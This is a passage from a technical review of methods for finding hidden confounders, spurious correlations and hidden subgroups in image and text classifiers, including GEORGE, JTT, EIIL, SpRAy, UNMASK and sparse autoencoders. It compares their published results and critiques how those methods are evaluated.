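where γ sets the strength of the contamination and the proxy consists wholly or partly of the batch factor. One can think of a stain that looks like a feature of the tumour. The contaminated biology then contributes to both the slide and the outcome. Overall, DECAT called these signals spurious in only 5–20% of cases. Transfer was often significant, from 37% of cases with a weak proxy that only partly followed the batch factor to 87–88% with a strong one that followed it fully. But the proxy moved the scores much less than direct confounding did, so D often missed it.

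On the same contaminated representations, DECAT also classified genuine shared biology as spurious in up to 15% of cases. If proxies are the main concern, a spurious classification may be only weak evidence, because it may occur nearly as often for sound signals as for contaminated ones. Steiner and colleagues suggest using larger cohorts, several cohorts that differ in different ways, or nonlinear probes.

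A confounder can also enter the measurements nonlinearly. When Steiner and colleagues passed only the batch factor through a random neural network, detection of direct confounding fell to about 15% for both families of models. They consider this case unlikely in practice. When they made the whole measurement process nonlinear by passing biology and batch through separate networks, average detection was back at 45–48%. Compared with the baseline simulation, however, detection rose for the linear models (from 32% to 52% for CCA and from 28% to 50% for JIVE) and fell for the nonlinear ones (from 61% to 45% for CLIP and from 61% to 40% for DisentangledSSL). The nonlinear models' advantage in the baseline simulation therefore depends on how the confounder enters the data, which a user would not know.

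## Finding hidden groups from clusters and errors

DECAT compares cohorts that differ in the confounder. An analyst who has only one dataset and no record of the confounder can instead try to find *hidden groups*, subsets that differ in an unrecorded attribute and on which a model may behave differently. The analyst can then compare the model's accuracy across the groups or retrain it with the groups balanced.

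Researchers look for hidden groups in the geometry of the representation and in the model's errors. Examples that share an attribute may lie close together, so clustering can find them. A model that relies on a confounder should misclassify examples in which the confounder points to the wrong label. Both approaches need an assumption because pooled data alone cannot reveal a confounder. Clustering assumes that the confounder dominates the geometry, while error-based methods assume that the model learns the confounder first and misclassifies the examples that don't fit it.

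Much of this research uses Waterbirds, the bird photos whose backgrounds tend to match the type of bird. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the make-up of the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird does not match the background in 240 of the 4,795 photos, or 5%. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate and would misclassify exactly those 240 photos.

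### Clusters in the representation

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, which trains an ordinary classifier and then clusters its representations. It clusters each class separately, because clustering all the data at once would mostly reproduce the classes. GEORGE then retrains the model with Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, using the clusters as the groups. For each human-labelled subclass on which the first model did poorly, one cluster contained a large share of the subclass's examples, and those examples made up more of the cluster than they would by chance.

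Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, work out how strong a confounder must be for its exceptions to stand out. In their model, an example with label y = ±1 has the representation

x = (B·a, y, noise),

where a = ±1 is the confounder, which agrees with the label with probability ρ, and B is its strength relative to the real signal. They prove that every exception lies closer to the average of the other class than to that of its own class whenever

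(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1.

The left side is the pull of the confounder towards the wrong class, and the 1 is the pull of the real signal towards the right one. B only has to exceed 1.05 if the confounder agrees with the label 95% of the time, but it has to exceed 2.24 if they agree 60% of the time.

The real signal in this model is identical to the label, so there are no hard examples. In practice, an unusual tumour may lie closer to the other class even without a confounder. Examples where the confounder and label disagree also add little to the variation within a class when they are rare. The confounder's variance within a class is 4ρ(1 − ρ)B², while each noise direction has variance 1. At 95% agreement, B must exceed 2.3 for the confounder to vary more than a single noise direction, and at 99% it must exceed 5. Analysts often keep only the directions of greatest variance before clustering, which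 could discard the confounder.

Clusters can also follow real subtypes. GEORGE's test data included photos of skin lesions, some with a coloured patch beside the lesion. GEORGE often split the lesions without a patch into several clusters, and *No Subclass Left Behind* reports that this subclass does consist of two distinct groups. This is useful for finding subtypes, but it makes confounders harder to identify. Clusters of tumour slides could follow the cancer type, the grade or the hospital, and the clustering does not show which. Computing AUROC within clusters does not help, because grouping similar examples makes the case-mix problem worse.

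### Clustering on predictions as well

Domino, from 2022, adds the model's behaviour to the geometry. It fits a mixture model in which each group has its own typical representations, labels and predictions. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, use a version without the labels. It chooses the groups S₁, S₂, … that give a high value of

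Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where zᵢ is the representation of image i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. With γ = 0 this is ordinary clustering by appearance, and a larger γ gives the predictions more influence. The representation comes from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions, because the model under test may discard features that would help to describe a group.

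Using class labels to form the groups can distort the evaluation, because one group may simply be the healthy patients whom the model called ill, and accuracy in that group is zero by construction. Bissoto and colleagues fitted the groups on validation images and then assigned test images to them without using the test labels.

Bissoto and colleagues first added two artefacts to chest X-rays, each correlated with the diagnosis, and treated one of them, a hospital tag, as unrecorded. Comparing patients with and without the recorded artefact missed the larger performance gap that the tag caused, but the groups that Domino found captured it. On the original X-rays, where nobody knew the relevant groups, a classifier for enlarged hearts was right about 90% of the time in most of the 15 groups but less than 60% of the time in some. Accuracy varied much less across groups based on recorded attributes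 such as age and sex. The discovered groups did not match those attributes well, so they reflect something else, which the researchers could not identify.

In a second dataset, of skin lesions, the classifier was only 5% accurate on one group. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. A hidden attribute could explain this, but grouping lesions by the classifier's predictions can produce similarly low accuracy without one. Suppose 1% of lesions are malignant and a classifier recognises 90% of malignant and 90% of benign lesions. Its accuracy is then about 8% on the lesions it calls malignant and 99.9% on those it calls benign. The discovered groups also matched the size and colour of the lesions, which suggests that predictions alone did not determine them. A comparison with groups formed only from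 predictions would have shown how much the lesions' appearance added.

### Clustering explanations

The representation contains much that a classifier ignores. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from 2019, therefore clusters explanations of the classifier's decisions. For each image, an attribution method calculates how much each pixel contributed to the output, which gives a heatmap hᵢ. SpRAy links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with links of strength

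sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

It then uses eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links to give closely linked heatmaps similar coordinates, and groups the heatmaps by those coordinates. If a classifier recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, the heatmaps should form two clusters.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under hard conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with only ten in each rare group. One exception was a set of about 1,500 images of ovarian follicles, which had larger groups and a naturally occurring confounder. The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there:

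| Task | Confounder | Correct assignments to rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable clusters |
| Cancer in tissue from two hospitals | Colour cast | 82% (one rare group) |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy put 30 images into a group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there, which gives the 20%. For the tissue images, the table shows results for the more favourable of two versions of the dataset, and even in that version many assignments to the larger groups were wrong.

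These results also depended on human help. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the coordinates and drew the clusters by hand. They knew the confounder and tried many settings, including which network layer to take the explanations from. They doubt that someone looking for an unknown confounder could reproduce the results.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries of other confounders. In the other version of the tissue dataset, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few slides from one hospital. The bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so it predicted the label. In the photos of blond people, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that this colour also correlated with the label in their sample, but they had no background colour labels to check this.

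### Treating mistakes as the hidden group

Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, uses a model's errors instead of clusters. It trains a model briefly, collects the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples weighted more heavily. If the first model relied mainly on the background, its mistakes should mostly be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

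Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this works. Suppose the confounder agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples, and the first model's prediction follows the confounder except in a small share ε of cases. The model then gets a share ε of the ordinary examples wrong and 1 − ε of the exceptions. The share of exceptions among its errors is

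(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, figures meant to resemble Waterbirds, 72% of the errors are exceptions.

The share of errors that are exceptions falls as the confounder agrees with the label more often. At ρ = 0.98 and the same ε, it is only half. At ρ = 0.999, a dataset of 1,000 examples has one exception among about 21 errors. If the confounder always agrees with the label, every error is an ordinary mistake, even though the model may depend entirely on the confounder.

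Mislabelled examples cause a similar problem. Suppose the model follows the background exactly (ε = 0, ρ = 0.95), but 5% of the photos, chosen at random, have the wrong label. Correctly labelled exceptions and mislabelled ordinary photos then each make up 4.75% of the dataset, and the model gets both wrong, so half of the supposed minority group is mislabelled photos. A second model trained with extra weight on this group will learn from the wrong labels.

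An error set also doesn't show that there is a confounder. A model that has learned only the right features still makes mistakes on blurred or unusual images, and JTT would include those images in its error set. The formula assumes that the model relies on a confounder, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

JTT also has to stop training the first model at the right time, because a large network eventually fits nearly all its training examples, including the exceptions, and the errors disappear. Kumar points out that researchers usually choose the stopping time using validation data with group labels. JTT and EIIL train without confounder labels, but Garg and colleagues note that both rely on such labels for validation, whereas GEORGE does not.

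Garg and colleagues propose training a network, then splitting each class into easy examples, which the network classified correctly, and hard ones, which it did not. The network then learns to predict these finer categories. The process can repeat, and the method needs no group labels to decide when to stop. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in a set of celebrity photos, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a patch. These figures don't show how many examples from other groups also ended up in the hard branches.

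### Searching for the split that most violates invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced EIIL, which infers environments from a first model and passes them to a method that needs environments, such as IRM or Group DRO. Such methods look for a representation Φ whose relation to the label is the same everywhere:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every value h.

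EIIL keeps the first model fixed and looks for the environments in which it violates this condition most. It gives each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e and defines the loss there as

R̃ᵉ(w) = (1/N) · Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w · Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where Φ(xᵢ) is now the model's output and w is a number that multiplies it. EIIL then chooses the probabilities that maximise

‖∇_w R̃ᵉ(w)‖ at w = 1.

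The gradient is zero if scaling the model's outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A large gradient means the model's predictions are underconfident or overconfident there.

Suppose a model sees only the background, which matches the bird in 90% of photos, and assigns a probability of 90% to the matching bird. The gradient over all the photos is zero because the model's confidence is right on average. If the photos are split into one environment where bird and background match and another where they don't, the model should be more confident in the first and reverse its predictions in the second. Both gradients then have a size of about 0.2.

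Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises this example. It considers a label y, a valuable feature v and a spurious feature z, all binary, and makes two claims:

- If environments differ in how often y agrees with z, a model that uses only z violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible.
- If the model uses only z, the split into examples with y = z and examples with y ≠ z violates the condition as strongly as possible.

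EIIL can therefore recover the exceptions exactly if the first model relies on the confounder alone. If the first model uses a mixture of v and z, exact recovery is not guaranteed, though the environments may still be useful. On Waterbirds, one inferred environment contained mostly matching photos and the other mostly exceptions. Creager and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst group was 18% higher than with ordinary training.

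With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, one can find the best split by hand. Increasing w lowers the loss on every correctly classified example and raises it on every misclassified one. The gradients are largest when one environment contains all the correct predictions and the other contains all the errors, because the examples' contributions within each environment then don't cancel. At its optimum, EIIL therefore selects the same examples that JTT would take from the same first model. It has the same problems with mislabelled and unusual examples, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

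Both methods also need the confounder to be the cue that the first model relies on most. EIIL failed on Lin and colleagues' coloured digits when colour was the stable feature. Colour was also the stronger cue, so the first model's errors were mostly digits whose colour suggested the wrong label.

### Exceptions that the model has memorised

Kumar looks for exceptions after training, when the model classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. The idea is that a network can classify most waterbirds with one shared rule about water but has to memorise the waterbirds on land individually. Memorised predictions should be more fragile, so Kumar blurs every training photo and flags those whose predicted class changes. This takes two passes through the trained model and doesn't require choosing when to stop training.

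On Waterbirds, the test flagged 71% of landbirds on water and 70% of waterbirds on land, but only 7% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged photos (37%) had mismatched backgrounds, because photos with matching backgrounds are much more common.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged photos and retrained the model with all four groups sampled equally often:

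| | Ordinary training | Groups from the blur test | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy in the worst group | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The improvement is large, but it comes from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. The type of perturbation probably matters too. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes and colours, so a lake or forest in the background remains recognisable. If the confounder were a fine detail, such as a trace of image compression, blurring would remove it from the ordinary examples, and their predictions might change instead.

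### Better accuracy is indirect evidence

Papers on hidden groups often report worst-group accuracy after retraining, as Kumar does. A gain shows that the new weights helped, but they may have helped even if the method did not detect the groups correctly.

In Kumar's experiment, sampling the four groups equally also balances the two classes. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training photos but half of the examples drawn for retraining, and the worst group consists of waterbirds. Balancing the classes alone would have raised the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, while Kumar's groups raised it to about 13%, so the blur test contributed a good deal. But Kumar did not train a model with only the classes balanced, so the test's share of the 23.5-point gain is unknown.

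Delzer and Bender used the same correction methods with SpRAy's groups and with the true groups, and compared average accuracy across groups. One method, which makes a network less sensitive to the confounder, reached 79.6% on the images of squares with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. On the ovarian follicles, the same method fell from 79.8% with the true labels to 68.8% with SpRAy's less accurate ones, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected model. But another correction method did slightly better on the follicles with SpRAy's labels. Delzer and Bender think unreliable model selection is the likely cause of such fluctuations, because in most datasets each rare group had only two validation images. A difference of several points can therefore be poor evidence of the quality of the groups.

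### Comparing discovered groups with known ones

A more direct way to evaluate a method is to hide known groups from it and check whether it finds them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark with three kinds of known group, or *slice*: groups in which an attribute's usual correlation with the label fails, rare subclasses, and groups with many wrong labels. The score is precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical examples that belong to the known group.

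Yu and colleagues' own method, MCSD, looks for examples that have a high loss and lie close together. It gives example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ · Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise, and the sum of the weights has an upper limit. The results were:

| Method | Broken correlations | Rare subclasses | Wrong labels |
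|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Spotlight and PlaneSpot also search for groups with many errors. All four methods were more precise on groups with wrong labels than on the groups that matter for confounding. A discovered group could be any of the three kinds, so someone still has to look at the examples and work out why the model fails on them. Yu and colleagues also note that this type of evaluation depends on the recorded attributes and may miss real patterns that nobody annotated.

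Researchers usually compare each known group with whichever discovered group fits it best, which can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a known group makes up a fifth of the examples and a method returns 20 random groups. On average, the best of the 20 will have four or five members of the known group among its top ten, for a precision of about 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a single random group. A user without labels would not know which of the 20 to look at.

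Choosing and testing a group on the same data causes a related error. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, and 1,500 images are divided at random into 15 groups of 100. The best and worst groups will typically differ in accuracy by about ten percentage points. With new images assigned at random to the same two groups, the difference would average zero. Methods that search for errors exaggerate this effect, so an analyst has to fix the rule that defines a group before applying it to new data.

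### Groups with names

Clusters don't come with names, so a hospital can do little with the finding that a model fails on "group 7". Two recent methods address this by using concepts that people defined beforehand.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named properties, called concepts, such as "lake in the background", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified validation images and finds the concepts that most affect the predictions when their values are changed. It then clusters the images by the model's scores for these concepts. To name a cluster, it looks for the concepts whose values most affect which images belong to it.

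Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, on celebrity faces, and on MetaShift, where most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. With one type of concept bottleneck model, precision at 10 was:

| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

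CB-SLICE's lead is hard to interpret as progress on unknown confounders, because its concepts for Waterbirds included the background, which is the confounder, and the network had learned to recognise it from labelled examples. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete and accurate set of concepts. K-means, which uses neither errors nor concepts, did badly on all three datasets, so the confounder did not dominate the geometry enough for simple clustering to find it.

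CB-SLICE also found groups that nobody had planned. Some misclassified landbirds were medium-sized, and size may be a proxy because about 94% of medium-sized birds in this dataset are waterbirds. In a task that required adding two handwritten digits, a group of errors came from badly written 3s that the model read as 2s, which are just hard examples rather than signs of a proxy.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose CAPRA for hospitals that lack records of variables such as age, camera and image quality. They argue that clinicians find purely data-driven groups hard to interpret. CAPRA instead trains a predictor for each named variable and uses a small labelled set of patients to correct the predicted probabilities. It then compares the audited model's accuracy across the predicted values. An auditor might learn, for example, that the model fails on poorly lit images.

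CAPRA's groups can also replace those that a correction method would otherwise use. With JTT, accuracy in the worst group rose from 60.3% to 73.2% on retinal images, from 27.6% to 41.0% on skin lesions, and from 61.5% to 66.9% on chest X-rays. With a method that retrains only the network's last layer, worst-group accuracy on the X-rays fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. CAPRA reduces the number of confounder labels a hospital needs, but someone still has to name each variable and label some examples, so it can't find a scanner artefact that nobody has named.

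### A group without errors

Error-based methods search the examples a model gets wrong, but the examples it gets right for the wrong reason are usually far more numerous. In one experiment in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) took waterbirds from photos with water backgrounds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The classifier identified 93.2% of them correctly on other water backgrounds but only 40.6% on land. An error-based search would have missed this group because the classifier was 92.0% accurate on the original photos.

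In another experiment in the same paper, Mansouri searched for such a group without using the background labels. The classifier was linear and used representations from a frozen network. For each photo, CLIP supplied a background score b, which measured how much closer the photo was to a description of water than to one of land. The search looked for a weighted subset of one class in which the following quantity was small:

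F = min over a of the average of p(1 − p)(z − a·b)².

Here z is the score that the classifier uses to tell the birds apart, and p is its predicted probability. If z is almost a multiple of b within the subset, the classifier's score contains little information beyond the background score.

The design avoids several problems of earlier evaluations. Mansouri used validation data to fit the rule for selecting photos, froze the rule, and applied it once to untouched test data, keeping the background and group labels sealed until then. Over five training runs, the classifier was 98.8% accurate on the selected photos and F was about 0.005. The selected photos barely overlapped with those on which the classifier had its highest losses, so an error-based search would have missed the group.

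But F is also small whenever the classifier is confident, because it includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. When Mansouri replaced the difference between water and land with a random direction, the search found groups with a similarly low F, so the result doesn't show that the background made the selected group unusual. The search also started from a suspected confounder, since Mansouri had chosen water and land in advance. He did not change the backgrounds of the selected photos, which would have tested whether the classifier's correct predictions depended on the backgrounds.

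## Naming the suspected feature and changing it

Changing a photo's background can test whether a classifier relies on it, but someone must first suspect the background. Several recent methods generate candidate features automatically, discard those unrelated to the label, and change the rest to see which affect the model's output.

### Explanations that need a suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's decisions could reveal unknown confounders by themselves, as researchers had hoped. They trained image classifiers on data in which they had planted spurious signals. In a set of hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image of a child before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. Other networks learned from images with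 added stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then computed heatmaps of the kind that SpRAy clusters and compared them with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the bone-age network that relied on the tag. It was still 0.46 to 0.61 for a normal network given the same tagged images, so the heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the network did not use. With the blurred background, none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the problem.

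Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who knew nothing of a possible spurious signal gave the faulty classifier a median of 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with none. Among those who had been warned, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies.

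*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon proposed another way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and argued that some of them may be effective after all. But Adebayo and colleagues had established which networks were faulty more directly, by adding the signal and watching the predictions. Later methods are meant to let people run that test without knowing the signal.

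### From unlabelled text to a list of rules

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for suspected features in text classifiers. Its main task uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier studies had found that classifiers treat shared words as a sign of entailment and negation as a sign of contradiction, so Ravuru and Srivastava could check their results against those findings.

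The procedure has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it suggests up to five superficial patterns, and writes each as a line of code that is true or false for any sentence pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what the description says, and GPT-4o repairs faulty rules. Merging near-duplicates and discarding broken rules reduces 625 candidates to 172.
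3. A program runs every rule on all the examples and tests its association with each label. The association has to be significant, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, both in the examples used for discovery and in a held-out 30%. The ten best rules go on to the next step.
4. The program looks at examples where a rule points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the rule is false.
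5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to make the rule false while keeping the correct label the same. The rule's own code checks the first condition and Qwen3-32B checks the second.

For each rewritten example, Ravuru and Srivastava compute

Δp = P(associated label | rewritten text) − P(associated label | original text).

They conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level.

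### What happened when the patterns were gone

By this standard, BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten MNLI patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Five of the ten show the range:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
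| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

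The procedure recovered the known biases. Ravuru and Srivastava also conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. The average drop is about as large as for negation, and the test failed because it had only 27 examples, which by their own calculation gave it 34% power. The odds ratio of 10 is also unreliable, because the reported percentages imply that the pattern occurred in only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of which were contradictions. The row above is better evidence, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on 78 rewritten examples that did affect BERT.

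Film reviews gave a different result. The procedure found ten rules in each of two collections, mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "stupid", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Thirteen of these rules had enough examples for the rewriting test, and BERT relied on none of them. The average changes were −0.3 points in one collection and −0.7 in the other. The rewriting had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost "superb" still praised the film in other words. This seems a likelier explanation than that of Ravuru and Srivastava, who expected the result because such words express what the task measures. That would also be a reason to expect a good classifier to use them. The result, from a single training run, shows that BERT does not depend on those particular words. It is also a useful control because rewriting a text didn't necessarily lower the classifier's confidence.

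### Reusing the rules as group labels

Because the rules are code, they can also sort the training data into groups for a correction method. With K labels, each rule defines 2K groups, such as contradictions with negation and contradictions without it. Ravuru and Srivastava draw equal numbers from all the groups, so that negation no longer predicts the label in the new sample. They can then retrain only the classifier's last layer, a method that normally needs hand-labelled groups.

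They tried this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of some demographic groups correlate with toxicity. BERT's accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Six of the ten rules contained words for demographic groups, and together they covered all of the eight groups that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female".

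Simpler ways of finding rules gave lower accuracy with the same retraining. The single words most associated with a label gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after UNMASK's statistical filters, and GPT-4o's suggestions without any filters gave 65.1%. Dropping the one rule that failed a stricter version of the rewriting test raised accuracy only from 70.7% to 71.8%, less than the variation between training runs. With another correction method, single words did better than UNMASK's rules (69.3% against 66.0%), so the ranking depends partly on the correction method.

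### Candidates from inside the representation

UNMASK cannot find a pattern that no line of code can express, such as a writer's tone, and its rules apply only to text. A *sparse autoencoder* takes its candidates from the representation itself. It is a small network that rewrites a representation h as a longer list of numbers z, called features, of which only a few are nonzero for any one input. One common version computes

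z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂)),
ĥ = W₂z + b₃,

where TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. The idea is that a large collection of texts contains many concepts, but any one text contains few. Unlike a coordinate of the original representation, a feature often corresponds to a single concept. To name a feature, researchers show a language model some texts in which its value is high and others in which it is low, and ask what the first set has in common.

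The usefulness of these networks is disputed. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reviews two large evaluations with negative results. The first tested classifiers on 113 tasks that involved detecting known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than those trained on the original representation. In the second, four simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting 500 concepts, and prompting or further training was better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After such results, a team at Google DeepMind gave the research lower priority.

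Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks someone specified the concept in advance. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original, so it has no advantage for detecting a concept already named. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. In one study they describe, researchers selected the features that best predicted how many readers clicked on a headline, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or analysing topics. An unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection, because once it has a name, people can label the data for that concept and check the association without the feature.

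The same procedure could list the features of a slide's representation that predict a TP53 mutation. The list would include real signs of the mutation, but a pathologist might recognise one of the other features as a scanner artefact. Peng and colleagues suggest searching for spurious correlations in health models this way, but their main examples are headlines and the internal workings of language models.

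### Correlated, present or used

A probe need not use everything its representation contains, and sparse features make it possible to check this feature by feature. If fᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction, and e is what the reconstruction misses, a linear probe's score is

w·h + b = Σᵢ zᵢ (w·fᵢ) + w·e + constant.

Feature i *correlates with the label* if zᵢ tends to be higher for mutated tumours. It is *present in the representation* of a slide if zᵢ is not zero. The probe *uses* it if removing it changes the score. The change is −zᵢ(w·fᵢ). Suppose a feature for one hospital's stain has the value 2. If w·fᵢ is 0.3, removing the feature lowers the score by 0.6. If w·fᵢ is 0, removing it doesn't change the score, however well the stain predicts the mutation. UNMASK's statistical filters show only that a feature correlates with the label. Its rewriting test checks whether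 the whole classifier, not just the last layer, uses the feature.

A failed removal is harder to interpret, because information about the stain may remain in other features or in e. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example. They trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from biographies, using data in which, for instance, the professors were men and the nurses were women. They then removed the 20 features most closely tied to gender, retrained, and measured

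(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training data − accuracy before).

A score of 1 would mean that removing the 20 features worked as well as balancing the data. The best score over four pairs of professions was 0.066. Balancing the data helped, so gender clearly mattered, but removing the features did little. An auditor could not conclude from such a small change that a classifier ignores gender.

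The list of features also depends on the training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one language model, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared 30% of their features, so two auditors using the same model and data could list different suspects. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments, combining eight autoencoders made the features more repeatable but required more computation.

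Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,000. Their theory is that larger autoencoders add rarer concepts to a stable core of common ones. The theory is compatible with the 30%, which comes from a very large autoencoder, and suggests that a common confounder, such as a large hospital's stain, is easier to find than a rare artefact. But even in this theory, an autoencoder cannot separate two concepts that always occur together in its training data. If every slide of one cancer type came from one hospital, the stain and the tissue could end up as a single feature.

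### A shortcut without a name

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches the representation for a suspected feature without naming it. It starts from examples of different classes that receive the same prediction. If a classifier labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake as waterbirds, the two photos may share the feature responsible, which here would be the water.

For each class, the method collects examples that the classifier correctly assigns to it and examples of other classes that it wrongly assigns to it. It then learns K directions, the columns of a matrix A, and projects each representation v onto the space they span:

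s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

It chooses A so that the frozen last layer still makes the same prediction from s, with a penalty for moving s far from v. Finally, it retrains the last layer to predict well from v but badly from s.

Accuracy in the worst group rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on celebrity faces, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays. Much of this gain does not require finding a shortcut, since a simpler method that retrained the last layer using only class labels reached 90.3%, 72.2% and 72.7%. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones on the X-rays, the method still worked better than with no directions.

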